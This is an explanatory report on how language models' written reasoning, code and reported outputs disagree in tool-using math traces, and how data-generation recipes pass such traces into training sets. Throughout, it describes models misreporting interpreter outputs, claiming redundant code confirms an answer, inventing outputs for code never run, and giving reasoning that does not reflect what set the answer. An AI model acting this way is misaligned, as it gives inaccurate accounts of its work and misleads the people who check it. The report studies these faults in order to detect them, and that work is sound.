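# Mismatch between written reasoning and executed code in tool-using math traces

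## What is a tool-using math trace, and where can its prose and code disagree?

A tool-using math trace is the full record of one attempt at a math problem by a language model that can run code. It contains the model's explanation in ordinary language, the programs it wrote (usually in Python), whatever the interpreter returned, and the final answer. Developers also collect thousands of traces and train other models to imitate them.

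The parts of a trace can contradict each other. A model may explain one calculation and program another, or run a correct program and then report a number that the program never printed. The interpreter detects neither error because it only executes the code. Checking the final answer also misses some of these errors, because the answer is sometimes right anyway.

### From chain of thought to tool-integrated reasoning

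The format descends from chain of thought, the practice of having a model write out its steps before it answers. In the prompting version, researchers put a few solved examples before the question for the model to imitate. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, write each example as a triple ⟨x, t, y⟩, where x is the question, t the steps in plain language and y the answer. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of three. Here t is "two cans of three is six, five plus six is eleven", and y is 11. For a new question, the model has to produce both t and y, so it does both the planning and the arithmetic.

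Models in 2022, at least, were weaker at arithmetic than at planning a solution. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) point out that a model which gets each addition right 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting fifty in a row right. Gao and colleagues tested this weakness by taking GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, and replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. The solve rate of Codex, an OpenAI model for code, fell from 65.6% to 23.1%. They then compared 25 pairs of solutions, and in 16 of them the model had written nearly identical steps for the easy and the hard version, so the failures in those pairs were in the arithmetic.

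In program of thought, the model writes its solution as a program, and an interpreter runs it to get the answer. For a question about a farmer who sells the eggs she does not eat or bake with, an example program from Chen and colleagues sets `total_eggs` to 16, `eaten_eggs` to 3 and `baked_eggs` to 4, subtracts the eaten and baked eggs from the total, and multiplies the result by `dollars_per_egg`. Program of thought raised Codex's accuracy on GSM8K from 63.1% to 71.6%.

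PAL (program-aided language models), a similar method from the same year, has the model alternate each step in words with the line of code that carries it out. The words are written as comments, which Python ignores, and the interpreter runs the whole program once, at the end. On word problems, the comments did not improve results further, so Gao and colleagues omitted them and kept only descriptive variable names. In that form, Codex solved 72.0% of GSM8K and 61.2% of the version with large numbers.

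Most of that gain comes from the interpreter. When Gao and colleagues had the model write the same kind of program but work out the result without running it, the solve rate on GSM8K dropped from 72.0% to 23.2%. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated the effect of writing code from the effect of running it more carefully, using six models and 1,113 problem instances from 40 algorithmic tasks. Plain-language reasoning reached 17.21% accuracy, code that the model simulated reached 17.37%, and the same code run by Python reached 48.84%. The six models were small or ageing (GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 among them), and a stronger model would probably simulate code better. Still, the result explains why people trust an execution output more than the text around it, since the output is the only part of the trace that the model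 did not write. An output that the model invents without running any code is therefore a different fault from the mismatches covered in the rest of this report.

An interpreter can run a wrong program without raising an error, and Gao and colleagues claim only that the answer will be accurate if the program is correct. Chen and colleagues examined 198 failures on a set of questions about financial tables. They attributed 47% to wrong values in the variables, 33% to wrong logic, and another 15% to both, and judged the answer correct in the remaining 5%. An example in Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2024), *Python is Not Always the Best Choice*, shows how small such an error can be. The question gives the date as the last day of the first quarter of 2008 and asks for the date one year earlier. The Python program subtracts 365 days. Because 2008 was a leap year, it returns 1 April 2007 instead of 31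 March.

That slip is a mismatch between the question and the code. It becomes a disagreement inside the trace if the model adds a comment such as "go back one year" above the line that subtracts 365 days. Comments and the choice of variable names don't change what the interpreter computes, but they affect how well the model writes the program. When Chen and colleagues replaced meaningful variable names with a, b and c, the GSM8K score fell from 71.6% to 60.2%. In a similar test by Gao and colleagues, meaningless names lowered the solve rate from 71.8% to 59.0%, and adding comments to explain them raised it to 69.0%. But nothing checks whether the finished program matches its comments and names.

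### The notation, and the two links that can break

In program of thought and PAL, the trace normally ends when the program has run, and the printed value is the answer. In tool-integrated reasoning (TIR), the system returns each output to the model, which reads it and continues in prose, perhaps with another program, until it gives a final answer. In *TORA*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) trained a family of models to use this format, on traces that GPT-4 had written and that ended in the right answer. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4 scored higher with prose and programs interleaved (61.6%) than with programs alone (51.8%) or prose alone (42.5%).

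Gou and colleagues write a trace as

τ = r₁ a₁ o₁ … rₙ₋₁ aₙ₋₁ oₙ₋₁ rₙ

where r is a stretch of prose (r for rationale), a is a program and o is the output of running it. The last stretch of prose, rₙ, contains the answer. The loop that produces a trace has four steps:

1. The model reads the problem and everything in the trace so far, and writes rᵢ.
2. If rᵢ contains a final answer, the loop stops.
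3. Otherwise the model writes the program aᵢ, with rᵢ now in view.
4. The interpreter runs aᵢ and returns oᵢ. The system appends all three pieces to the trace, and the loop starts again.

ToRA allows at most three runs, but the trained models averaged 1.02 per problem, so the usual trace is r₁ a₁ o₁ r₂. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes current tool-using models with the same three parts, but uses c for code instead of a.

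Of the three links in this chain, only the one from the code aᵢ to the output oᵢ is mechanical. Unless the interpreter is broken, oᵢ is what the code computes. The model makes the other two links when it writes aᵢ after reading the reasoning rᵢ, and the next reasoning step rᵢ₊₁ after reading oᵢ. In both cases, the earlier text makes a matching continuation likely but does not guarantee it.

A prose-to-code mismatch occurs between rᵢ and aᵢ when the code does not perform the computation that the surrounding prose or comments describe. Comments matter because some ToRA traces start with a program instead of prose, so the only description of what the program should do is inside it.

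An output-to-prose mismatch occurs between oᵢ and rᵢ₊₁ when the prose after a run ignores, misreports or overstates what the output shows. The prose can give a different value from the output without a mismatch, as long as it accounts for the change. In one of the worked examples that Gou and colleagues gave GPT-4, the program returns an angle of −π/2, but the problem asks for an angle between 0 and 2π, so the next sentence explains this and adds 2π.

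### One problem, several ways to go wrong

Take the question: how many integers from 1 to 1001 are divisible by 3 or 5 but not by 15? There are 333 multiples of 3 in the range, 200 multiples of 5 and 66 multiples of 15. Every multiple of 15 is in both of the first two groups, and the question wants none of them, so 66 has to come off twice: 333 + 200 − 2 × 66 = 401. A program can also get there by trying every number:

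```python
count = 0
for n in range(1, 1002):
    if (n % 3 == 0 or n % 5 == 0) and n % 15 != 0:
        count += 1
print(count)
```

In a sound trace r₁ describes this count, a₁ is the program, o₁ is 401 and r₂ gives 401 as the answer.

Suppose r₁ still excludes the multiples of 15 but the model leaves `and n % 15 != 0` out of the program. This is a prose-to-code mismatch, and the interpreter prints 467, which is 333 + 200 − 66. If r₂ then gives 467 as the answer, the second link is intact, because the model has correctly reported the program's output even though the program is wrong.

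The opposite case is an output-to-prose mismatch. The program is correct and outputs 401, but the model answers 467 in r₂, perhaps because it did the sum itself and subtracted 66 only once. Xu and colleagues give a real example in which the problem asks for the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve y = ½x² − 9. The tool correctly returns 17, but the model answers 18, the figure from its own reasoning.

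Both links can fail in one trace, as in an example from the appendix to the ToRA paper. Gou and colleagues sort failures by cause, with no category for mismatch, and list this one under inappropriate tool use. The problem gives three complex numbers with absolute values 2, 3 and 4 and asks for the largest possible sum of the squared distances between them. According to a comment in the program, the next step finds the maximum of that expression under the given conditions. But the code calls `Max` from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, which only picks the largest item in a list, and the list here consists of the expression and the three conditions. SymPy cannot tell which item is largest, so it returns the list unevaluated, without a numerical answer. The model then reports 25, although the correct value is 87.

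A subtler form of the second break occurs when the prose overstates what the output shows. Another trace in the same appendix, which Gou and colleagues present as a success, concerns the infinite sum, from k = 1, of (k + 2) / (k! + (k + 1)! + (k + 2)!). SymPy returns the sum unsimplified, and the model concludes that it has no simple value. The output shows only that SymPy did not find one. The terms reduce to 1/(k + 1)! − 1/(k + 2)!, so everything cancels except the first piece, and the sum is ½.

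In the 1001 problem, suppose the model works out 401 by hand in r₁ and the whole program is `print(401)`. This is redundant code, meaning code that only repeats or prints a result the prose had already reached. The prose and code agree, but the run is no evidence for the answer, since it would have printed 401 whatever the true count was. If the model then writes that the code confirms the answer, it also overstates the output. Real cases are usually only partly redundant. In one ToRA trace, the task is to find two perfect squares that differ by 133 and have the smallest possible sum. The model finds the pair 13 and 6 in prose, by factoring 133, and uses the program only to square the two numbers and add them. The run produces the final 205 but does not test the search, which was the hard part. In 2022, Chen and colleagues reported a related problem in which models asked for a program without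 being given any examples sometimes put their reasoning in comments instead of code. To reduce this, they made the model less likely to produce the hash sign that opens a Python comment.

In a fourth variant, the mismatch doesn't change the answer. The model writes "up to 1001" but codes `range(1, 1001)`. Python ranges exclude their upper limit, so the program never tests 1001. It still prints the correct count, 401, because 1001 is 7 × 11 × 13 and would not have counted anyway. The prose and code disagree just as they did when the missing condition led to 467, but here the answer is right by luck. If the question had run up to 1002, which is a multiple of 3, the same slip would have given 401 instead of the correct 402.

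An example in the ToRA appendix reaches the correct answer despite a similar flaw. The problem asks where a fraction is undefined, which happens where two quadratics are both zero. The program stores two sets as `roots1` and `roots2`, but the condition it passes to SymPy is "not equal to zero", so each set holds every real number except the roots of its quadratic. The next line removes both sets from the real numbers, which leaves only x = 2, the root the quadratics share. The variable names and a comment about the roots are wrong, but the computation is correct.

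The last variant is harder to judge. The prose describes inclusion-exclusion, which adds the groups and subtracts the overlap, but the code is the loop shown above, which tests each number in turn. This is a prose-to-code mismatch if the code has to carry out the described procedure, but not if it only has to compute the same quantity. Anyone who counts mismatches has to choose between these standards, and the choice will change the total. This variant is also the most useful one to have in a trace. If the model gets 401 from the formula and the loop also prints 401, two separate methods agree, which is better evidence than agreement with a program that copies the formula.

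### Correctness, agreement and faithfulness

Correctness, consistency and faithfulness are separate properties of a trace. A trace is correct if its answer matches the true one. It is consistent if the code does what the prose describes and the prose accurately reports what the code returned. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what determined the model's answer. For example, a model might remember the answer 401 from a solution in its training data, write a flawless derivation and program, and give 401 regardless of what the interpreter returned. That trace would be correct and consistent but unfaithful, because it presents a remembered answer as the result of the derivation and program.

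Each property can hold without the other two. The cases below are versions of the 1001 problem. For each, we stipulate what determined the answer, since a reader could not tell from the written trace alone.

| Trace | Correct answer | Prose agrees with code and output | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, program and report match, and the model takes 401 from the output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The plan covers 1 to 1001 and the code stops at 1000; the model gives 401 from memory | Yes | No | No |
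| Plan and code both forget to exclude multiples of 15, and the report is 467; a hint in the prompt had already fixed that answer | No | Yes | No |
| The code prints 401; the model writes that it prefers its own hand count of 467, and the hand count did settle the answer | No | No | Yes |

Two faults can also cancel out. If the program omits the exclusion and prints 467, but the model answers 401 from its own sum instead of using the output, the answer is correct even though the code doesn't match the prose and the answer doesn't match the output.

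For this reason, a study of wrong answers cannot measure how common mismatches are. Gou and colleagues sorted 100 ToRA traces by what had gone wrong, and the largest group, at 38%, was faulty reasoning. Chen and colleagues also started from failures. A trace with the short range and the answer 401 would not have entered either sample.

The three properties also require different evidence. We can check the first against a reference answer. The second requires a close reading of the trace, and sometimes a rerun of the code with other numbers, as with the limit of 1002. The third requires an experiment on the model, because reading the trace cannot settle it. For instance, we can change the code's output before the model sees it and record whether the answer changes too.

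## How do mismatches get into training data?

Developers rarely write tool-using traces by hand. They have a model generate them in bulk, run the code, and discard the traces that fail some test. In the recipes below, the usual tests are whether the final answer is right and whether the code ran without an error, so a mismatch that affects neither goes into the training set. Some recipes also create mismatches by cutting up one model's text and having another model fill the gaps.

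### Sampling from a teacher

The simplest method is to prompt a strong model, the teacher, and keep the traces that end in the right answer. Gou and colleagues made the training data for ToRA this way in 2023. They had GPT-4 solve each training question from GSM8K and MATH once. Where it failed, they sampled ten more solutions and kept up to four correct ones. GPT-4 eventually produced a usable trace for 98.2% of the GSM8K questions and 83.1% of the MATH questions. They removed the traces with wrong answers or tool errors and called the remaining 16,000 ToRA-Corpus.

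The answer filter checks only whether the answer in rₙ matches the reference, and the error filter checks only whether each program ran. No step in the recipe compares the prose in r₁ with the program in a₁, or the output o₁ with the prose in r₂.

The mistake in the 1001 problem can pass both filters. The program with `range(1, 1001)` never tests the upper limit, but it runs without an error and still prints 401, so the trace stays in. In other versions of the question, the effect of the same mistake depends on the upper limit. Of every 15 consecutive integers, six are divisible by 3 or 5 but not by 15 (in the first fifteen, these are 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 12). If the upper limit is one of these six, the count is one too low. The other nine leave the count unchanged, so an answer filter would keep this mistake for 60% of all possible upper limits.

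We can put this more generally. Suppose that a share m of a teacher's traces contains a mismatch, that such a trace reaches the right answer with probability p, and that a trace without a mismatch does so with probability q. After the answer filter, the share with a mismatch is

mp / (mp + (1 − m)q)

With made-up values of m = 20%, p = 30% and q = 80%, the share drops from 20% to just under 9%, so an answer filter removes many of the mismatches that spoil answers. But if a mismatch has no effect on the answer, p equals q and the share stays at 20%. The filter is also weaker on hard questions, where even sound solutions often fail. If q is 5% and p is 3%, the share falls only to 13%. Gou and colleagues drew the extra samples for hard questions.

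They then enlarged the corpus with a method they call output space shaping. They trained smaller models on ToRA-Corpus and sampled 64 solutions per question from them, which gave 233,000 distinct traces that passed both filters. They also reused parts of some wrong traces, because they thought most begin plausibly and go wrong partway through. They cut each of these traces off after each line in turn and had a larger model finish the partial traces, which yielded another 69,000 traces with correct answers.

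A cut can fall anywhere, even between a comment and the line of code below it, so one model's comment can end up above another model's code. It can also fall after the original mistake. If the second model still reaches the right answer, it may have corrected the mistake openly or worked around it without saying so, or the mistake may not have mattered. The answer filter does not distinguish between these three cases.

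Training on programs alone would avoid these problems, but Gou and colleagues found that models trained without the prose scored lower. Another option is to judge each step instead of the whole trace, as the 2025 method rStar-Math does. *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The method builds solutions in code by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations from each point, and selects among them by each step's Q-value, an estimate of how good the step is based on the outcomes of the solutions that pass through it. This amounts to an answer filter at every step. It is finer than ToRA's, because a step that usually leads to failure gets a low value even if one solution through it succeeds. But a step with `range(1, 1001)` would get the same value as a correct one, since both lead to 401.

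### Filtering for useful code

Nobody can read through the larger datasets. OpenMathInstruct-1, a collection of solutions with code for problems from benchmarks such as GSM8K and MATH, has 1.8 million examples. Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) built a later dataset of similar scale, OpenMathReasoning, to train their entry for a mathematics competition between AI systems (*AIMO-2 Winning Solution*). It contains 540,000 problems from the Art of Problem Solving forums and 1.7 million solutions that use Python.

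The best open reasoning models of the time, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, would not produce such solutions when prompted. Moshkov and colleagues therefore used LIMO-Qwen-32B, which had received only a little training in long reasoning and still followed instructions well. They told it to write Python for every step that needed complex calculation, and it did so at least once for about half of the problems. They generated 1.2 million solutions this way and found many of them poor, because the code was often irrelevant or only verified what the prose had already worked out.

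To find the solutions in which the code mattered, they had an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, give every code block two labels:

- **Novel calculation or verification.** A block is verification if it serves to confirm an earlier result, and in particular if its output already appears in the text above it. Otherwise it is a novel calculation. If unsure, the judge has to choose verification.
- **Significant, moderate or trivial.** A calculation is trivial if it is easy by hand, such as solving a simple quadratic equation. It is moderate if it is tedious but possible by hand, such as solving four equations in four unknowns. It is significant if nobody could realistically do it by hand, such as comparing all 3,628,800 routes through eleven cities.

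Moshkov and colleagues kept a solution if at least one code block was both novel and significant, or if more than half of its blocks were novel and moderate. They also removed solutions with a wrong answer, no code, or more than two code blocks. Since the solutions they kept had at most two blocks, "more than half" meant every block. About 15,000 solutions remained, slightly over 1% of the total.

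The novelty label works well for redundant code. If the prose already contains 401 and the program is `print(401)`, the judge should mark the block as verification because the output is already in the text. But neither label concerns whether the program does what the prose describes, and the novelty label could favour some disagreements. Suppose the model gets 467 by hand, then runs a program to check, which prints 401. On a literal reading of the instructions, the block would count as novel because 401 doesn't appear above the code. If the program had printed 467, the block would have counted as verification. A sensible judge might call both cases verification because the purpose is the same, but the instructions end with a reminder to decide by whether the output appears in the earlier text. The filter also penalises the most useful kind of check, in which a formula and a search independently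 give 401.

The instructions for the significance label include five worked examples, and in two of them the prose contradicts the output. In the eleven-cities problem, the program prints a shortest route of length 251, which matches the sum of the route's legs, but the next sentence gives the total distance as 291. In the other, the program searches for non-negative integer solutions to 17x + 23y = 3284 and lists eight pairs, from x = 20, y = 128 to x = 181, y = 9. The prose then gives the solution as x = 11, y = 1, which is not on the list and makes the left side 210.

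The two examples are labeled "significant" and "moderate", and their explanations don't mention the discrepancy. The labels are fair as grades for the code, because they depend only on how hard the calculation is. Two examples are too few to show how common such errors are in the dataset. They do show that the judge could see the text after the code and could have compared the two, but its task didn't include that comparison. If anything, a judge would learn from these examples to overlook a misreported output.

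Moshkov and colleagues used the 15,000 solutions to train QwQ-32B in the new format, then had it write 700,000 more. They removed wrong answers and solutions without code, which left 260,000. They also tried the novelty and significance filters again, but dropped them because the filters lowered performance. They give no figures or explanation for this. Perhaps QwQ-32B had already learned to use code sensibly from the selected solutions, so the filters mainly reduced the amount of training data. Or perhaps code that verifies earlier steps is worth learning from. These explanations have different implications for redundant code, and the result doesn't support one over the other.

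In the last round, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the solutions from QwQ-32B and used it to generate more, which brought the total to 1.7 million. So the LLM judge examined only the first batch of code. It affected the final dataset only indirectly, through the models that learned from the 15,000 solutions.

The answer filter can also make mistakes in this dataset, because the forum discussions supplied an answer for only 190,000 of the 540,000 problems. Another 260,000 were proof questions that a model had rewritten to have an answer, and the discussions of the remaining 90,000 contained no answer. For those 350,000 problems, Moshkov and colleagues treated the most common answer among the generated solutions as the correct one. They describe doing this for the prose solutions, and presumably used the same reference answers for the solutions with code. If the most common answer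 is wrong, the filter keeps the traces that reached it and removes any that reached the right one.

In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected problems instead of code blocks. They had a teacher model solve each problem several times with Python and several times without it, and kept the problems on which Python substantially raised the teacher's accuracy. This should reduce redundant code, because code that only repeats the prose would not improve accuracy.

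They also compared two teachers with nearly equal scores. GPT-OSS-120B made many calls with short programs (137 tokens, or word fragments, per block), and MiniMax-M2.7 made fewer calls with longer ones (325 tokens). They chose GPT-OSS-120B because a small model learned more from its traces. Short programs may also be easier for a reader or an LLM judge to compare with the sentences that introduce them. But the selection criteria cover only the teacher, the problem and the length of the trace, not whether its prose and code agree.

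### Splicing code into existing prose

Since reasoning models write long prose and little code, some researchers add the code afterwards. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THOR*, divide the work between two models, a generator and a refiner:

1. The generator writes the next step of the solution in prose, up to a set length.
2. The refiner decides whether the step contains an operation that code could do better, such as solving an equation.
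3. If it does, the refiner separates the reasoning from the calculation and turns the calculation into Python.
4. The interpreter runs the program, and the result replaces the generator's own calculation.
5. The generator continues from the revised step.

The refiner receives each step in isolation, without the problem or the final answer. Chang and colleagues chose this design so that the refiner could not solve the problem in its own way. This keeps the trace close to what the generator would have written, and a fairly weak model is good enough for the job. But the refiner has to guess whatever the step leaves out. Suppose the generator is working on the 1001 problem and writes, "Now we count the numbers up to 1001 that meet the condition." The refiner doesn't have the condition, which is in the problem or an earlier step. Its program may run without an error and fit the sentence, but count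 the wrong numbers.

When the generator has already worked out a value, the procedure has two results for the same calculation, one from the prose and one from the interpreter. A comparison would cost almost nothing. It would not settle the matter, because a difference could also mean that the generator had miscalculated, which is the reason for bringing in code at all. But it would pick out the steps that deserve a closer look. The published algorithm has no such comparison and simply puts the interpreter's result in place of the generator's. (The recipe for MathCode-Pile, the dataset of mathematical text and code behind the MathCoder2 models, does match outputs against the results stated in the text.)

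After generation, Chang and colleagues filter the traces for format, code quality and difficulty. They remove traces with failed tool calls and problems that a model can solve without code. They also require each program to call a library such as SymPy or to contain a loop or a branch, which rules out `print(401)`. This rule depends only on how the program is built, so it would admit a program that passes hard-coded numbers to SymPy. None of the three filters compares a program with the sentence it replaced.

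In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) also changed the prose. They began DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with a sentence that proposed solving the problem with several Python calls. On 100 problems, this raised the share of solutions with code from 50% to 90%. But R1 still used the code badly in two ways. Sometimes it worked through a calculation in prose and only then wrote code to check it, which Li and colleagues call "delayed code computation". Other times it recalculated the code's output by hand, which they call "code result distrust".

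Cheng and colleagues give an example of a late check that failed to expose an error. Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a model they had not yet trained to use tools, was solving a counting problem with Burnside's lemma, which counts arrangements up to symmetry by taking an average. Its prose arrived at 2420/32 = 75.625, which must be wrong because a count has to be a whole number. The model then wrote its only program, which hard-coded the same faulty assumptions and rounded the result down to 75, hiding the sign of an error. The model gave 75 as its answer, but the correct answer is 88. An answer filter would remove this trace because the answer is wrong, but it would keep a trace with an equally uninformative check if the prose had been right.

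Li and colleagues tried to correct both habits by inserting hints into R1's reasoning. When R1 began a long calculation by hand, they added "It looks tedious, and we can use python code to simplify the reasoning" and opened a Python block. When it began to recheck an output, they added "We don't need to doubt the accuracy of python calculations". They first tried using language models to choose where to put the hints, but the choices were too imprecise, so they edited the traces by hand for 30 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. On one of these problems, the hints shortened the solution by about 5,000 tokens.

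They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the 30 edited traces and had it solve 820 other problems several times each. They then removed traces that had wrong answers or still showed either habit. The remaining traces and the original 30 made up a training set of 830 traces.

The researchers inserted the first-person sentence about not doubting Python into R1's reasoning at a point where R1 had just begun to check the output. The sentence expresses their opinion that the check was a waste of time, but a reader of the finished trace would think that R1 had considered checking and decided against it. The trained model wrote the later 800 traces entirely by itself, including any sentences of this sort. However, it had learned such sentences from examples in which they did not describe a decision R1 had made.

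An inserted hint does not necessarily create a mismatch. When a hint that Python would help is followed by a Python program, the prose and the code agree. But the trace is less faithful, because the written reason for running the code, or for accepting its output, is not the real one.

Another problem with the hint about doubt is that it holds only for the link from code to output, not for the link from prose to code. Li and colleagues make the same distinction. They discourage the model from rechecking Python's arithmetic but want it to keep checking the program's logic. The two are hard to separate in practice because a calculation by hand tests both. In the version of the 1001 problem where the program fails to exclude the multiples of 15 and prints 467, a hand count of 401 would reveal the missing condition. A filter that classes that hand count as distrust removes a trace in which the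 model caught its own faulty program.

Distrusting the tool can cause wrong answers as well as waste time. In the earlier example from Xu and colleagues, the model replaced the tool's correct 17 with its own 18. A model that had learned to accept outputs would probably have got that one right. The results from Li and colleagues suggest that the hints had little effect on accuracy overall. Their model averaged 81.3% on five benchmarks, and a model trained on 800 traces with only the opening sentence averaged 81.8%. The gain was shorter output, and *CoRT* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, puts the saving at 40–50% of tokens on the 2024 AIME problems.

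Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, go further and change what the trace says happened. They work with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and their tool is a calculator, not Python. They start from existing solutions in prose and treat them according to what is wrong with them:

- If a solution contains an arithmetic error, they cut it off at that step, replace the wrong value with the right one, add a calculator call, and have a model continue from there.
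- If the arithmetic is right but the final answer is wrong, they add a calculator call that exposes this, and again have a model continue.
- If the solution is already correct, they add a calculator call that confirms it.

In the first two cases, they generate several continuations and use the shortest one that ends in a correct answer. If none does, they insert the answer from a separate program that solves the puzzle exactly.

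The confirming calls are redundant by design. In the corrected solutions, the right value appears in the prose before the calculator call, so the trace shows a successful check where the original model had made a mistake. The inserted answers are the clearest case of unfaithful reasoning in any of these recipes, because they come from a search that is not in the trace. A consistency check might pass many of these traces, since the outputs are real and the surrounding sentences can match them. The problem is not visible in the scores either, since the model trained on these traces solved 35.8% of new puzzles on the first attempt, up from 26.4% for a model trained without the calculator.

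### Turning tool traces back into prose

Huang and colleagues do the reverse, rewriting traces with tool calls as pure prose to train a model that has no tools. Their solver, GPT-4.1-mini, chooses from a fixed set of functions built on SymPy, such as `solve_linear_system`, and supplies the inputs, rather than writing programs. They gave it 25,000 problems and kept the 11,600 traces that ended in the right answer.

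GPT-4.1-mini then rewrites each trace in three roles. As translator, it receives a function's name, description and inputs, and solves that small problem in words. As judge, it compares the translator's answer with the tool's original output. If they are not mathematically equivalent, the translator tries again, up to three times. As rephraser, it merges the plan, the tool calls and the translations into one continuous solution, under instructions not to mention SymPy or code.

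One of their examples concerns circles of radius 3 that touch two unit circles, which also touch each other. The solver uses SymPy to find the points at distance 4 from both (0, 0) and (2, 0), and gets (1, √15) and (1, −√15). The translator receives the same two equations, subtracts one from the other to get x = 1, and substitutes to get y = ±√15. The algebra is sound and the answers match, but the solver got the points from SymPy. The translator, a model whose task was to reproduce the tool's result in words, wrote the derivation afterward.

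This judge comes closest of all the checks in these recipes to a test for output-to-prose mismatches, because it compares prose directly with an execution output. But it checks only the final value, so a derivation with a wrong step and the right result will pass. It also runs before the rephraser rewrites the entire solution, and no later step in the pipeline compares the finished text with the tool outputs.

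When the translator repeatedly fails to produce a passage that passes the judge, Huang and colleagues leave the original tool call in place instead of discarding the trace. A trace can contain up to 15 calls, so discarding every trace with a failed translation would have eliminated most of the data. But the rephraser then has a result without a derivation, and its instructions require every step to build on the ones before. It has to make up the missing derivation or state the result without one. The translator failed most often on inequalities and equation solving, where the missing steps are likely to matter.

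The finished text contains no code or outputs, so by definition it cannot contain either type of mismatch. However, it presents a calculation as if the writer had done it by hand, when a tool produced the result. A student model that can do the algebra learns a valid method from this text, but one that cannot may still learn to write "solving the system gives" and follow it with a guess.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the rewritten traces. Its accuracy rose from 7.8% to 10.0% on AIME problems and from 41.2% to 43.1% on Olympiad Bench, another set of competition problems. On the easier benchmarks it fell, from 82.4% to 78.2% on MATH500 and from 95.5% to 91.1% on GSM8K. The researchers attribute the losses to overcomplicated reasoning on simple problems. They compared the model only before and after this training, without a second model trained on ordinary prose solutions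 to the same problems, so we cannot tell how much of either change comes from the hidden tool use.

A model can also start to describe calculations that never took place even if nobody has rewritten its training data. Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on traces with tool use and then tested it without a tool. The model still wrote programs, invented their outputs, and reasoned from them. Its accuracy on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, fell from 54.3% before this training to 34.1%, and 44% of its solutions hit the length limit before they were complete. Mixing ordinary prose solutions into the training data brought accuracy back up to 49.0%.

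## When does the code compute something other than what the prose says?

None of the recipes above makes the code follow the prose. Some researchers have tried to guarantee part of this by letting the program alone determine the answer. Their guarantee holds, but it is narrower than it first appears.

### What Faithful Chain-of-Thought guarantees

A model that reasons only in prose can work towards one number and answer with another. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give an example from GSM8K. John has 13 Lego sets, sells some of them for $15 each, buys eight video games for $20 each and has $5 left. The question is how many sets he still has. The model multiplied 13 by 15, added the $5 to get $200, and then answered 0, a number that its steps do not lead to. (John needed $165, so he sold 11 sets and has 2 left.)

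Their method, Faithful Chain-of-Thought, has two stages. In the first, the model translates the question into a program with comments. In the second, an interpreter runs the program, and the result is the answer. One of their examples, slightly shortened, asks how many cars are in a parking lot after two more join the three already there:

```python
# 1. How many cars at the start? (independent)
n_cars_begin = 3
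# 2. How many cars arrive? (independent)
n_cars_arrive = 2
# 3. How many cars in total? (depends on 1, 2)
n_cars_total = n_cars_begin + n_cars_arrive
```

The model cannot run this program and then answer 0, because it writes nothing after the program. The program's output is the answer, and readers can see where the 5 came from in the last line. In tool-integrated reasoning, the model writes more prose after the run, so the output is guaranteed to come from the program but the final answer is not.

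The guarantee doesn't cover the comments. Lyu and colleagues note that their main experiments don't enforce any constraints between the comments and the code. If the third comment were changed to "How many cars left?", the program would still print 5.

It also leaves open whether the program states the right problem. *Logic-LM* (2023), which applies the same idea to logic puzzles, describes the reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". Lyu and colleagues don't need that condition, because even a wrong program accurately shows how the wrong answer was produced. But formulating the problem is often the hard part of getting the right answer.

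The guarantee does not explain why the model wrote that program. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation stage is still opaque. The model could have worked out the answer first and written a program to fit it.

Lyu and colleagues also measured how well the comments and code agree. Each comment lists the earlier steps that its line depends on, so a script can check whether the code uses exactly those variables. They estimated that 1.0% to 8.9% of the generated solutions on five sets of word problems broke this rule, a rule against circular dependencies, or both. The variable check would still pass a line that subtracts where the comment calls for a sum, as long as the line uses the right variables.

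They also asked crowd workers with Python experience to judge 100 solutions to word problems, all with correct answers. The workers found 92% completely correct, 3% with wrong comments and 2% with wrong code. For the rest, they thought the question was flawed or were confused. An answer filter would keep all of these solutions, so the 5% with a fault would have gone into a training set. The figure is rough because the sample is small and some faults that workers reported in other tasks turned out not to be real. It also comes from Codex on grade-school problems. Harder problems leave more room for error, while newer models probably make fewer mistakes.

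### Four kinds of departure

The code can solve a different problem from the one in the prose. Suppose a box holds five red and four blue balls, and the model writes that it will find the chance of drawing two red balls without putting the first one back. It then runs:

```python
from fractions import Fraction
print(Fraction(5, 9) * Fraction(5, 9))
```

This prints 25/81, the probability if the first ball does go back. The probability the prose describes is 5/9 × 4/8, or 5/18.

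The code can also drop or add a condition. The 1001 problem showed what happens when the program leaves one out. An added condition can be harder to notice, because it may be a single option in a library call. Here the prose says that the program will find all real solutions of x² = x + 6 so that the model can add them up:

```python
from sympy import symbols, solve
x = symbols('x', positive=True)
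print(solve(x**2 - x - 6, x))
```

The option `positive=True` restricts x to positive numbers, so SymPy returns only 3 and leaves out −2. The sum should be 1, but the model will probably report 3. If the problem had asked for the largest solution, the same program would have led to the right answer.

A third possibility is that the model works out a value in prose and types it into the program as a constant. In the 1001 problem, the model might divide 1001 by 15, get 66.7, and wrongly round up to 67 multiples of 15. Its program could then be:

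```python
multiples_of_15 = 67
print(333 + 200 - 2 * multiples_of_15)
```

The output is 399 instead of 401. The interpreter did the sum correctly, but the error was in the count, which it never performed. The prose and code disagree if the model wrote that the program would count the multiples, but not if it wrote only that it would combine the three counts.

Lastly, a comment can describe an operation that the next line does not perform:

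```python
# 130 pupils, 40 per bus, rounded up to whole buses
buses = 130 // 40
```

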